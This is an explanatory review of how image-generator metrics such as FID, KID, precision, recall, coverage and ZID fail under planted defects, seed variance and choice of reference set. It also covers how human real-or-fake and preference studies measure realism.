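The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1 can score perfectly against a bell curve. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, exploited this weakness with actual images. The program started from 512 images of random noise, each 64×64 pixels, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception-v3 features closer to those of a sample of ImageNet photographs. The finished images are still unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, much lower (better) than the 58.6 that a separate set of 512 real photographs got against the same reference sample. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for the photographs.

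The baseline of 58.6 is high because FID has a large upward bias with only 512 images. The noise images avoided this bias because the program had fitted them to one particular sample, including its chance features. Against a fresh sample, they would probably lose most of their advantage and score about the same as real photographs.

Scoring artificial and real features equally would still be a bad failure, and using more images would not fix it. Chen constructed a population of features that forms two clusters but has the same mean and covariance as the features of real CIFAR-10 photographs, then drew independent samples from it. With 2,000 images per set, FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99.

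KID did no better, scoring the noise images −0.000052 and the real photographs 0.0000086 (lower is better). When the means and covariances match, KID's cubic kernel can detect little except differences in the average products of three features, and these were evidently too small to show above the sampling error. The noise images' score was negative because KID subtracts the error expected between two independent samples, and these images were closer to the reference sample than an independent sample would be.

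Chen's own statistic, ZID, did separate noise from photographs. It pools the real and generated images and measures how similar the images within each set are to one another, using a neighbour ranking, a wide Gaussian kernel and a narrow one. The test then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" 499 times and recomputes the score each time to show what values to expect when the labels mean nothing. The noise images scored 17.2, higher than all 499 shuffles. The held-out photographs scored 0.86, and about a third of their shuffles scored at least as high.

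ZID can also indicate whether generated images are too alike or too varied, but here it was inconclusive because the noise images were more alike than photographs under the wide kernel and less alike under the narrow one. Chen warns against reading the shuffling result as an ordinary significance level, because the test assumes independent sets and the program had fitted one set to the other.

### Changes in shift, spread and variety

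The noise images target a single weakness. To test a wider range of faults, Chen drew two separate samples of 200 real photographs, altered the features of one sample, and counted how often each metric gave a significantly different score. With the 5% threshold that Chen used, a metric that detects nothing still raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10:

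| Alteration | FID | KID | Density | Recall | Coverage | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features pulled 5% towards their average | 8% | 6% | 96% | 68% | 18% | 97% |
| Random noise added to every feature | 7% | 7% | 86% | 26% | 39% | 68% |
| All features shifted in one direction | 67% | 97% | 15% | 5% | 10% | 91% |
| Two of the ten categories removed | 93% | 88% | 6% | 10% | 86% | 85% |

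FID and KID detected missing categories and shifts well, but at this sample size they barely detected a small change in spread. FID can even score a severe defect as better than a mild one. When Chen compared a mild and a severe loss of spread 100 times, FID gave the severe case the worse score only 27 times. A likely reason is that with so few images FID consists largely of sampling error, and pulling the features together also reduces that error.

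In a broader test with eight kinds of alteration, each of the 12 established metrics had at least one kind that it detected no more than 8% of the time, while ZID detected every kind at least 70% of the time. But Chen designed ZID and chose the alterations and their strengths, so someone with no stake in the result needs to repeat the comparison.

### A battery of simple cases

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran about 15 checks on six realism metrics and six diversity metrics, including precision, recall, density and coverage. The "real" and "generated" data are points from simple mathematical distributions, usually 1,000 of each, rather than images. The correct behaviour is therefore known, and a program can mark each metric as passing or failing.

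In one check, both sets are bell curves, and the generated one slides past the real one. The scores should rise until the two coincide and then fall again. In another, the real data form ten clusters and the generated data lose nine of them, either one at a time or with all nine shrinking together. A third places the two sets on thin shells of different radius around the same centre, which means that they never overlap. The table shows whether four of the metrics behaved correctly on these and other checks:

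| Check | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curves slide past each other | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, with one outlier added | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Nine of ten clusters vanish one at a time | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Nine of ten clusters shrink together | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| One wide cluster replaces two separate ones | pass | pass | fail | fail |
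| A ball sits inside a ring without touching it | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Shells of different radius | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Cubes that share 20% of their volume | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| One different dimension among many identical ones | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Recall fails when nine clusters shrink together for the same reason it misses the shortage of dogs in the example with 90% cats and 10% dogs. In the last check, the two sets differ by six standard deviations in one dimension, so that dimension alone separates them almost perfectly. But once 1,000 dimensions with the same distribution in both sets are added, distance barely distinguishes them. Two real points are typically 44.7 apart, and a real point and a generated one are 45.1 apart. None of the 12 metrics passed this check or the one with the overlapping cubes.

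Räisä and colleagues also required metrics to score close to 1 for identical sets and close to 0 for separate ones. Including these requirements, each metric received 30 marks. Density passed 18, coverage 13, precision 11 and recall 9. Density can reach about 200 in some of the high-dimensional checks, but this doesn't indicate better data than the score of about 1 for identical sets.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish that a generator is good in absolute terms, so they advise using the scores only to compare generators, if at all. They also recommend testing how the scores change with dataset size. They advise against precision and recall when outliers are likely, but consider precision a reasonable choice for detecting invented clusters. Where several metrics suit the purpose, they recommend computing all of them to see whether they agree.

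They respond to the objection that toy data are unrealistic by arguing that a metric which fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. This is convincing for checks such as the shrinking clusters, which resemble a fault that generators have, but less so for the cubes, since nobody expects encoder features to form a uniform cube. Some of the failures at the extremes are also less serious than they look. For example, if identical sets score 0.7 instead of 1, an evaluator can see this by computing a real-versus-real baseline.

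Two later papers treat the failures as real and try to fix them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes two new metrics and tests them on the battery with the original code. It scores one case more strictly. When generated points cover the real population but also spread far beyond it, Räisä and colleagues accept either a high diversity score, because every region is covered, or a low one, because few generated points land where real ones are common. The new paper accepts only the low score because it holds that coverage should reflect how common each kind of data is. It also traces differences between runs to the battery's random numbers, which depend on a Python function whose output changes between sessions.

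*GICDM* (2026) applies a correction for hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional data to be near neighbours of many others. With the correction, coverage metrics did better on several checks, including the shells and two bell curves with different widths.

### Distorted photographs

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) began with an even simpler case, comparing the corners of two different pentagons. Precision, recall and coverage were all 1.00, density was 2.50, and the Fréchet distance was 0. They then took 5,000 web photographs from LAION-5B, compressed each one with an autoencoder, added random noise to the code and decoded it, which visibly degraded the images. With the original photographs as the reference set and DINOv2 features, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at all six noise levels. Coverage never fell below 0.99, and density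 only moved from 1.21 to 1.18.

This test is unusually easy to pass because the reference set contains the original of every distorted image. A distorted photograph lies close to its original in feature space, so it falls inside the original's ball. A generator that works from noise lacks this advantage unless it copies reference images. The result therefore shows that these metrics accept damaged copies of the reference images, but not that they would accept new images with the same damage. Repeating the test with separate photographs as the reference would show whether they do.

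Vashist and colleagues propose replacing the balls with direct averages of the distances. Their Chamfer distance has a fidelity half, the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and a coverage half, the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. The fidelity half rose steadily with the noise, from 31.38 to 34.96. They see another advantage in the coverage half, which improves as the generated set grows. When they used 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real ImageNet photographs in place of generated images, the coverage half fell from 10.57 to 9.90 to 9.56, while recall stayed at about 0.5.

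That advantage is doubtful because all three sets came from the same population. A score meant to describe the generator should not change between them, so recall's steadiness is arguably correct. Like FID, the Chamfer distance needs equal sample sizes for a fair comparison.

### Small anatomical defects

In some uses, a defect in a small part of the image matters more than the rest. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested such defects using real brain MRI scans of patients with tumours. They either blurred only the edge of the tumour, at three strengths, or left the edge alone and changed the pattern of brightness inside the tumour. Surgeons and radiotherapists rely on the edge to decide what to remove or irradiate, so a generator that blurred it would produce dangerous training data.

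Deo and colleagues compared the usual metrics with a practical test, in which an existing program outlined the tumour in each altered scan. Generated scans have no correct outline to compare with, so they trained a second network to predict how well each outline would overlap with an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted overlap was 0.948 on unaltered scans.

| Strength of alteration | Blurred edge | Altered brightness |
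|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.881 |

Deo and colleagues write that nearly all the other metrics, including FID, KID, precision, recall and an adapted version of LPIPS, showed negligible changes. This is plausible because the last pooling layer of Inception-v3 averages over the whole image, and a tumour's edge covers very little of it.

However, the heat map that accompanies the claim is weaker evidence than it seems. It appears to standardise the changes across 19 scores in each row. The CT score, which measures how well generated features fit the clusters of real ones, has a value of about 4.24, and nearly all the others are near −0.24. Standardising 19 numbers gives these values whenever one is far larger than the rest. The chart therefore shows that the CT score changed far more than the others, but not whether the others changed slightly or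 not at all.

On scans of blood vessels, FID worsened strongly with both Gaussian noise and Rician noise, the kind that MRI scanners produce. The predicted overlap fell from 0.907 to about 0.80 with the strongest Gaussian noise, but to 0.45 with the strongest Rician noise. A large change in FID therefore did not indicate which kind of noise would ruin the outlines.

### Copied scans and a missing anatomy

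Deo and colleagues also replaced between 5% and 45% of a set of scans with copies of training images. As the share of copies rose, FID and KID improved while a measure of authenticity dropped, so a better FID with a worse authenticity score is a possible warning sign of copying. Repeating images within the set had little effect on most metrics, including the Vendi score.

FID and KID also improved when Deo and colleagues removed a whole class of anatomy, the people who lack a particular small artery at the base of the brain, who made up about 20% of the vessel scans. This seems to contradict Chen's result, in which FID detected the loss of two CIFAR-10 categories 93% of the time. The size of the visual difference probably explains the discrepancy. Inception-v3 learned to tell apart CIFAR-10 categories such as frogs and ships, but the absence of one small artery barely changes its features.

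The outlining program didn't detect these faults either. Its predicted overlap stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 throughout the copying and removal, because it scores each scan separately and all of these scans were real.

### Differences due to procedure and chance

Two older problems concern how FID is computed. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, recount that Chong and Forsyth proved in 2020 that FID has a bias that depends on both the sample size and the generator, and proposed extrapolating to an infinite sample. Parmar and colleagues later showed that careless resizing and JPEG compression can change FID by as much as a claimed advance. Vashist and colleagues' experiment with real ImageNet photographs shows the size of the first effect. Against the full training set, 10,000 photographs got an FID of 4.13, 30,000 got 1.37 and 50,000 got 0.85. Evaluators now usually generate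 50,000 images and use the same resizing code for every model. Validation photographs get 1.68, compared with the 0.85 above, which also confirms that copying training images improves FID.

Dufour and colleagues asked how much of a difference in FID is due to chance. A training seed is a number that determines all the random choices in a training run, and a sampling seed determines the noise from which the finished model generates images. Published error bars, where they exist, usually come from changing only the sampling seed. Dufour and colleagues trained several hundred SiT flow models on ImageNet. In the main experiment, they trained the same model 25 times, changing only the training seed, so any difference between the copies was due to chance. They scored each copy ten times with different sampling seeds.

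The average FID of the retrained copies ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. The standard deviation was 0.438 between copies and 0.137 between repeated samples from the same copy, so retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as resampling. Scoring one model many times therefore gives a precise FID for that model but isn't enough to show whether its training method is better.

They separated the causes by changing one kind of randomness at a time. Varying only the noise that training adds to the images reproduced 77% of the spread in FID, varying the network's random starting values reproduced 67%, and varying the order of the photographs reproduced 51%. These sources overlap, since independent sources would combine to a standard deviation of about 0.50, but the standard deviation with all three varying was 0.44. As a control, they retrained the model 24 times with every seed fixed. Tiny rounding differences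 between processors still made the networks' weights differ by 5–6%, but the standard deviation of FID was only 0.047.

Larger models and longer training did little to reduce the spread in FID between copies. Across four model sizes and many stages of training, the spread was between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. Tuning guidance strength separately for each copy cut the spread from 1.26% to 0.67%, but it also changed the ranking, and 8 of the 25 copies moved by at least five places. For the largest model, the best seed reached the same FID in 1 million steps that the worst seed reached in 2 million, so a researcher who tried 20 seeds and published only the best could report a twofold speed-up without having improved anything.

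Dufour and colleagues treat any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive in their summary, raise the threshold to 2% in their advice to practitioners, and write elsewhere that a gain below 3–4% needs confirmation with several training seeds. The strictest threshold best fits the usual comparison, in which each method has one training run. If the two methods are equally good and each has a spread of 1.3%, the difference between them has a spread of about 1.8%, and about 95% of chance gaps will be no larger than 3.6%. At an FID of 1.50, a 3.6% gap is about 0.05.

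Applying the percentages to scores that low is an extrapolation, though, because the models in the main experiment scored about 35 without guidance and 7.4 with it. Dufour and colleagues also describe 1.3% as a target for this type of model on ImageNet, not a universal constant.

### The choice of reference photographs

Even with a fixed procedure, the evaluator must choose the real images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, changed the reference set while keeping the same generator, the text-prompted model Stable Diffusion 1.5. The only generation setting they varied was the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. More steps generally produced better individual images according to ImageReward, a network that predicts which pictures people will prefer. If FID measured the same thing, it should have improved too.

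It did on two collections of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. On ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30K, which contain many kinds of scene, FID got worse as the images got better. Lee and Pak then checked whether FID followed precision or recall more closely across the eight settings. The table gives the share of the variation in FID that each one accounts for:

| Reference set | Content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
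| FFHQ | Faces | 99% | 67% |
| CelebA-HQ | Celebrity faces | 95% | 0.1% |
| MJHQ-30K | Pictures from the Midjourney generator | 73% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 categories of object | 69% | 95% |
| Flickr30K | Captioned photographs | 31% | 85% |
| COCO | Everyday scenes | 68% | 83% |

FID mostly tracked precision on faces and recall on varied collections. Lee and Pak connect this to how tightly the real images cluster in feature space. The typical distance from an image to its 80th nearest neighbour is about 11 on CelebA-HQ and about 16 on Flickr30K. This measure accounted for 71% of the difference between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps. The pattern held when they used KID or replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, so it isn't specific to one encoder or formula. They recommend using tightly clustered reference sets such as FFHQ, or publishing the density figures alongside FID.

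The evidence is limited because each percentage in the table comes from eight points and the density result comes from six datasets. Precision also accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation on ImageNet and COCO. Lee and Pak acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may simply fit some of these subjects better than others. Their mathematical model explains why FID should respond more strongly to quality on some datasets, but not why the response should reverse.

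The advice to choose a concentrated reference set is hard to follow for an unconditional generator, because the reference normally has to represent the population the model trained on. The evaluator can instead interpret FID differently for a model that generates only faces than for one that generates many kinds of images.

### Whether real generators have these defects

Planting a defect shows whether a metric reacts to it, but not how often generators have it. At least one of the planted faults, loss of variety, is common. Chen varied the strength of guidance in DiT-XL/2, a class-conditional diffusion model, on six ImageNet categories. At the lowest setting, average recall was 0.75 and precision was between 0.4 and 0.65. At the highest, recall fell to as little as 0.025 while precision reached as much as 0.89, which is a severe loss of variety. FID, KID and ZID all had their best scores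 at the same intermediate setting, so FID worked reasonably well on this fault in a real model, though it didn't distinguish poor images from repetitive ones.

Noise images with the right covariance are at the other extreme. No ordinary training method is designed to produce them, and they become a practical concern only when someone trains a generator directly to minimize FID. The blurred tumours fall in between, because Deo and colleagues altered real scans to imitate an error they expect generators to make but did not measure how often generated scans contain it.

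Real generators also tend to have several faults at once, and a metric that handles each fault alone may not handle them together. When Deo and colleagues scored a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on the vessel scans, precision, recall, density and coverage fell almost to zero for all three, so these metrics couldn't rank them. The GAN beat the VAE on several of the distance metrics, but the predicted quality of its vessel outlines was 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the VAE.

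Comparisons between real generators have no known answer to check a metric against. Vashist and colleagues compared StyleGAN-XL with DiT-XL/2, whose FIDs were close, at 2.09 and 1.92. Their own fidelity scores for the two models were far apart, at 76.17 and 58.00, with DiT-XL/2 the better. They take this as a sign that FID no longer separates good models from better ones. They may be right, but no one deliberately introduced a difference between these models, and the disagreement between the metrics doesn't show which one is wrong. Settling that requires other evidence, such as whether people can tell the images from photographs.

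## Human studies: can people tell generated images from real ones?

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, mixed real ImageNet photographs with images from either StyleGAN-XL or DiT-XL/2 and asked participants which images were real. Participants misjudged 15.3% of the images in the StyleGAN-XL test and 28.6% in the DiT-XL/2 test, so DiT-XL/2's images were much harder for them to tell from photographs.

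Human studies suit unconditional generators because participants don't need a reference image, only knowledge of what real faces or bedrooms look like. Researchers use three main designs. In a real-or-fake test, people see one image at a time and say whether it is real. In a side-by-side test, they see two images and choose the real one or the better one. In a rating test, they score each image, for example from 1 to 5 for quality. Asking which image is real measures realism, while asking which is better measures preference, and the answers can differ.

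### Real or fake, with and without a time limit

*Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (Denton, Chintala and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the small tests run by early GAN researchers. Fifteen volunteers judged whether images shown for 50 to 2,000 milliseconds were real or generated. They mistook about 40% of the new model's images for real ones, compared with 10% for an earlier GAN. Both models were trained on CIFAR-10.

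Such tests differed in their instructions, viewing times and participants, so their results were hard to compare. Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) proposed a standard procedure, Human Eye Perceptual Evaluation (HYPE), with timed and untimed versions.

In the timed version, an image appears, at first for 500 milliseconds, and four distorted images follow it to erase any afterimage. The person then answers "real" or "fake" and learns the correct answer. Correct answers shorten the next exposures and wrong answers lengthen them, always staying between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. After many images, the exposure should settle near the length at which the person is right about 75% of the time, and a longer exposure means a better generator.

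In the untimed version, each person judges 50 real and 50 generated images without a time limit. The score is the human error rate, the share of all 100 images that the person misjudges. An error rate of 50% means that people do no better than guessing. These are the results for four unconditional GANs trained on celebrity faces of 64×64 pixels:

| Generator | Timed score | Error rate | Generated faces called real | Real faces called fake |
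|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | 439 ms | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% |

The two versions rank the generators consistently, but the untimed one cost about $60 per model instead of $360 and took each person ten minutes instead of an hour. The StyleGAN results are hard to reconcile, though. A threshold of 439 milliseconds should mean that people were right about three-quarters of the time when they saw an image for that long, yet a separate group with unlimited time did no better than chance. The timed scores are therefore more trustworthy as a ranking than as a measure of how long people need to spot a fake.

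The table also shows why a test needs real images. People called 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces real, but they also called 60.7% of the real faces real, because they were inclined to answer "real". Without the second figure, the first would make StyleGAN look more successful than it was. People also make more errors on real photographs as the generator improves, because they lose confidence in the clues they were using.

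Zhou and colleagues then compared two ways of sampling from a StyleGAN trained on the FFHQ portraits at 1024×1024 pixels. The truncation trick keeps the noise close to its average, which makes the faces more typical and less varied. People misjudged 27.6% of images with truncation and 19.0% without it. FID was much worse with truncation, at 13.8 compared with 4.4 without it. The two results may be compatible, because people judged faces one at a time, while FID also penalises lost variety.

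### From error rate to distance

A person's verdicts also say something about the total variation distance between the generated and the real population. Suppose that people call a share $r$ of real images real and a share $g$ of generated images real. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy is

$$a=\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12(1-g)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(r-g)$$

A person's answer is a yes-or-no test, and total variation is the largest gap in pass rates that any such test can find, so the distance must be at least as large as the person's gap:

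$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\;\ge\;|r-g|=|2a-1|$$

If people shown equal numbers of real and generated images call 70% of the real ones and 50% of the generated ones real, they are right 60% of the time, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.2. The distance could be larger because a better observer might see differences that these people miss, so 50% accuracy doesn't show that the distributions match.

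The bound also applies when accuracy is below 50%. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes earlier research on "hyperrealism", in which people judged some generated faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than real faces. An accuracy of 40% again implies a distance of at least 0.2, because people are detecting a difference even though they misinterpret it.

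Side-by-side tests need a different conversion because two images offer two chances to find a clue. Suppose a fifth of real photographs contain a detail that the generator never draws, a fifth of generated images contain a mistake that no photograph has, and everything else matches. The distance is 0.2. An ideal observer who sees one image is right 60% of the time, but one who sees a pair finds a clue in 36% of pairs, guesses on the rest, and is right 68% of the time. In general, a side-by-side accuracy of $a$ above one half guarantees only

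$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{2(1-a)}$$

which is about 0.11 when people are right 60% of the time.

### Training, viewing time and the choice of images

If the bound depends on the observer, it should rise when observers improve. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured this rise for faces in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They tested 524 people online, each on images from one generator. Three of the five generators were GANs that start from noise. The other two, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5's image generator, worked from written prompts. The real photographs came from FFHQ.

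After a first test, some participants watched a video of one to three minutes about the typical faults of their particular generator, did five practice questions, and took a second test with new images. The table gives this group's accuracy on single images, with the distance that it implies:

| Generator | Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Distance at least, before | Distance at least, after |
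|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Noise | 58.0% | 68.4% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| StyleGAN3 | Noise | 65.1% | 79.2% | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| GRAM-HD | Noise | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 82.0% | 93.9% | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Prompt | 89.4% | 97.4% | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The generators did not change, so the whole increase comes from what people had learned to look for. StyleGAN3, for example, leaves small oval or diamond-shaped marks in the skin that are hard to see without enlarging the picture. The learning also lasted. Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and none of 20 comparisons showed a significant decline.

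Training can also lower accuracy. After other participants watched a general video about all five generators, their accuracy on single images in the Stable Diffusion test fell from 88.0% to 81.2%, mostly because they began to mistake real photographs for generated ones.

StyleGAN2, the oldest generator in the table, was the hardest to detect. One reason is that it was trained on FFHQ, while the prompted models made polished, idealised portraits that look unlike FFHQ's ordinary snapshots. A high detection rate for a prompted model therefore shows that its pictures differ from FFHQ, and a different prompt might have reduced the difference. Guo and colleagues used only 30 generated images per model in the main study, so the detection rates partly depend on those particular images.

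*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) shows how much the choice of images matters. In this online experiment, 165 people completed 233 sessions of 20 portraits each and were right 54% of the time. Pavão prompted Midjourney with captions of real photographs, ran each prompt several times, and kept the most realistic results. This selection is a fair model of what people post online, but evaluating a generator's typical output requires random samples. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so an evaluator who chose the images could move the average almost anywhere in that range.

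Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their quick answers were close to random while slower ones were more accurate. But participants chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more careful. Zhou and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on the effect of time because their program set how long people saw each image.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 192 people judged original images and copies that had been shared on social media, printed, or photographed from a screen. They were less accurate on the degraded copies and more accurate after studying a few labelled examples. If an evaluator compresses the real and generated images differently, the study may measure whether people can spot the compression.

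The effects of screening and payment are harder to assess. Zhou and colleagues admitted only people who classified at least 65% of images correctly in a qualifying test, and paid them two cents per correct answer. Stein and colleagues did not screen for skill but gave everyone 40 practice images. They paid £1.80 plus a tenth of a penny per correct answer, so a perfect score of 200 added only 20 pence. Neither study varied the pay, so its effect on error rates is unknown.

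Practice or screening probably explains some of the differences between studies. Untrained people in the StyleGAN2 test of Guo and colleagues were correct about 57% of the time. The screened evaluators of Zhou and colleagues were correct 81% of the time on untruncated StyleGAN faces, and the practised participants of Stein and colleagues were correct 78.5% of the time on StyleGAN2-ada faces. The comparison is rough because the generators and image sizes also differ, but an error rate is hard to interpret without a description of the judges.

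### Preference and ratings

A preference test compares two generators directly. In *Distilling Specialized Orders for Visual Generation* (2025), people compared a class-conditional ImageNet model with its baseline on 21 pairs of images and chose the new model 64.33% of the time. Yang and colleagues used grids of nine images instead of single ones and allowed ties. Neither design shows whether the winner looks real unless one option is a photograph, because people can prefer one poor image to another.

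Preference tests also require many more comparisons as the number of generators grows. Stein and colleagues ran 41 tests comparing generated images with real photographs, but comparing every pair of generators within each of their four datasets would have taken 197 tests.

Rating scales can show what is wrong with an image, but raters often disagree. *FestDPO* (2026) had 15 people rate 320 images from text-prompted models on a scale of 1 to 5. The average correlation between two raters was 0.35 for how well the image matched its prompt and 0.32 for aesthetics. Averaged ratings are more reliable. If two raters correlate at 0.32, the averages of two separate groups of 15 should correlate at about 0.88. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the whole group shares, and these raters were collaborators, lab members and friends of the researchers.

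Evaluators of microscope images have used both designs. In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026), eleven experts saw one real and one generated image of microtubules, which are protein filaments inside cells, together and could not reliably pick the real one. A statistical test for equivalence placed their accuracy within 8.6 percentage points of chance. This is stronger evidence than merely failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is small. Six people had rated images from an earlier simulator of the same filaments on a seven-point scale for structure, background, lighting, noise and overall quality, and their ratings showed a gap on every one. The newer generator followed the filament layout of a real image, so the experts had one fewer clue than they would with an unconditional generator,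 which has to produce the layout itself.

The clearest example of a shared bias concerns attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them every face was AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was.

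Mannering and colleagues then looked only at the two real photographs in each set, neither of which could contain a generation error. People tended to give a higher rank to the one they found more attractive, whichever instruction they had received. The bias was weaker under the fidelity instruction, so careful wording reduces it but doesn't remove it.

To test how attractiveness could affect a leaderboard, the researchers used the rankings to simulate 10,000 tournaments scored with Elo ratings, a chess system in which players gain points by beating opponents. When attractive generated faces competed against less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. The second lead was smaller because the average difference in attractiveness was 9.8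 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 33.8 in the first matchup.

A face generator could therefore win a preference test by making everyone better-looking than the population it is meant to reproduce. A real-or-fake test should expose this if people know the population well, but attractiveness may bias that test too. Mannering and colleagues describe an experiment by Makowski and others in which people saw only real faces and had to guess which were AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more likely people were to think it real.

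### Forty-one generators against FID

The study by Stein and colleagues is the most useful human evidence on generators that work without a prompt. They tested 41 models, of which 13 were trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ and eight on photographs of bedrooms. None used outside data. The ImageNet models were class-conditional, while the face and bedroom models were unconditional.

At least 25 people judged each model, for a total of 1,036 participants and 207,000 answers. After the 40 practice images, each participant judged 100 real and 100 generated images one at a time, with no time limit, and learned the correct answer after each. Participants knew that exactly half the images were real. Trial runs had shown no significant difference in error rate between the first and second halves of the test, so most learning probably happened during practice.

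Diffusion models fooled people most often on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces there was no significant difference between GANs and diffusion models, but only one diffusion model took part. FID often ranked the models differently. The table compares some of them, with the last column giving the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features instead of Inception-v3 features:

| Training set | Generator | Type | Human error rate | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 |
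|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 14.8% | 1.79 | 548 |
| Bedrooms | ADM-dropout | Diffusion | 38.7% | 2.20 | 60 |
| Bedrooms | DDPM | Diffusion | 26.7% | 5.18 | 230 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 15.3% | 2.91 | 215 |
| ImageNet | ADM | Diffusion | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203 |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| Faces | StyleNAT | GAN | 29.9% | 2.11 | 229 |
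| Faces | LDM | Diffusion | 18.6% | 8.11 | 227 |

Images from the GAN with the best FID on bedrooms were among the easiest to detect as generated. People's accuracy implies that the total variation distance between its images and real ones is at least 0.70. For ADM-dropout, whose FID is slightly worse, the lower bound is only 0.23.

Across the 28 generators of ImageNet, bedroom and face images, the correlation between human error rate and FID, calculated from published scores, is about −0.23. The ideal would be −1, because a better generator should have a lower FID and fool people more often. Without the two models with the worst FIDs, the correlation is about −0.08. When the distance is computed with DINOv2 features, the correlation across all 28 models is about −0.74.

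With DINOv2, the correlation between Fréchet distance and human judgement is about −0.92 for the eight bedroom models but only about −0.45 for the nine face models. The weaker correlation could easily be chance in so small a group. The study doesn't establish that either version of the Fréchet distance tracks human judgement for portrait generators, the simplest unconditional case.

Changing the distance formula helped much less than changing the encoder. KID and a version of FID corrected for sample size ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary Fréchet distance did on the same features. The flawed assumption that features follow a bell curve therefore seems to have had little effect on the ranking of these ordinary generators.

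Heat maps suggest why Inception-v3 does badly. Stein and colleagues used them to trace which parts of an image most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception-v3, these parts were typically outside the face in portraits and covered a single object in bedrooms. DINOv2 usually responded to the whole structure of the image.

Even with a good encoder, precision predicted realism poorly. A VAE had the highest precision of the nine face models when measured with DINOv2 features (0.86), but people misjudged its images only 8.8% of the time, the lowest rate of all.

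Later work partly supports the main conclusion about encoders. *GICDM* reuses the human error rates from Stein and colleagues and reports that they correlate significantly with realism metrics on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms when the features come from DINOv2 or its successor, DINOv3. Features from Inception-v3 and VGG-16 gave almost no significant correlations, and no encoder gave one on faces. Because the human data are the same, these results do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

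The choice of encoder matters less when scores are compared with human preferences for text-prompted images. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tests a related score with many encoders. The score's correlation with human preference was 0.73 for the encoders with the least suitable training data and 0.79 for those with the most suitable. Encoders with the same input size as Inception-v3 did slightly better than those with the same input size as DINOv2, at 0.760 against 0.743. The evidence for DINOv2 therefore comes from realism tests of models without prompts.

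The claim that diffusion models are the most realistic needs a similar qualification, because the advantage belongs to particular models that imitate a particular collection of photographs. Stein and colleagues compared models that had all been trained on the same photographs that participants saw as the real images. Guo and colleagues found that faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is also a diffusion model, were the easiest to detect.

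### Lost variety and unusual images

The disagreement between FID and people does not necessarily mean that FID is wrong. If diffusion models made convincing images with little variety, FID would correctly give them worse scores, and people would not notice the lack of variety.

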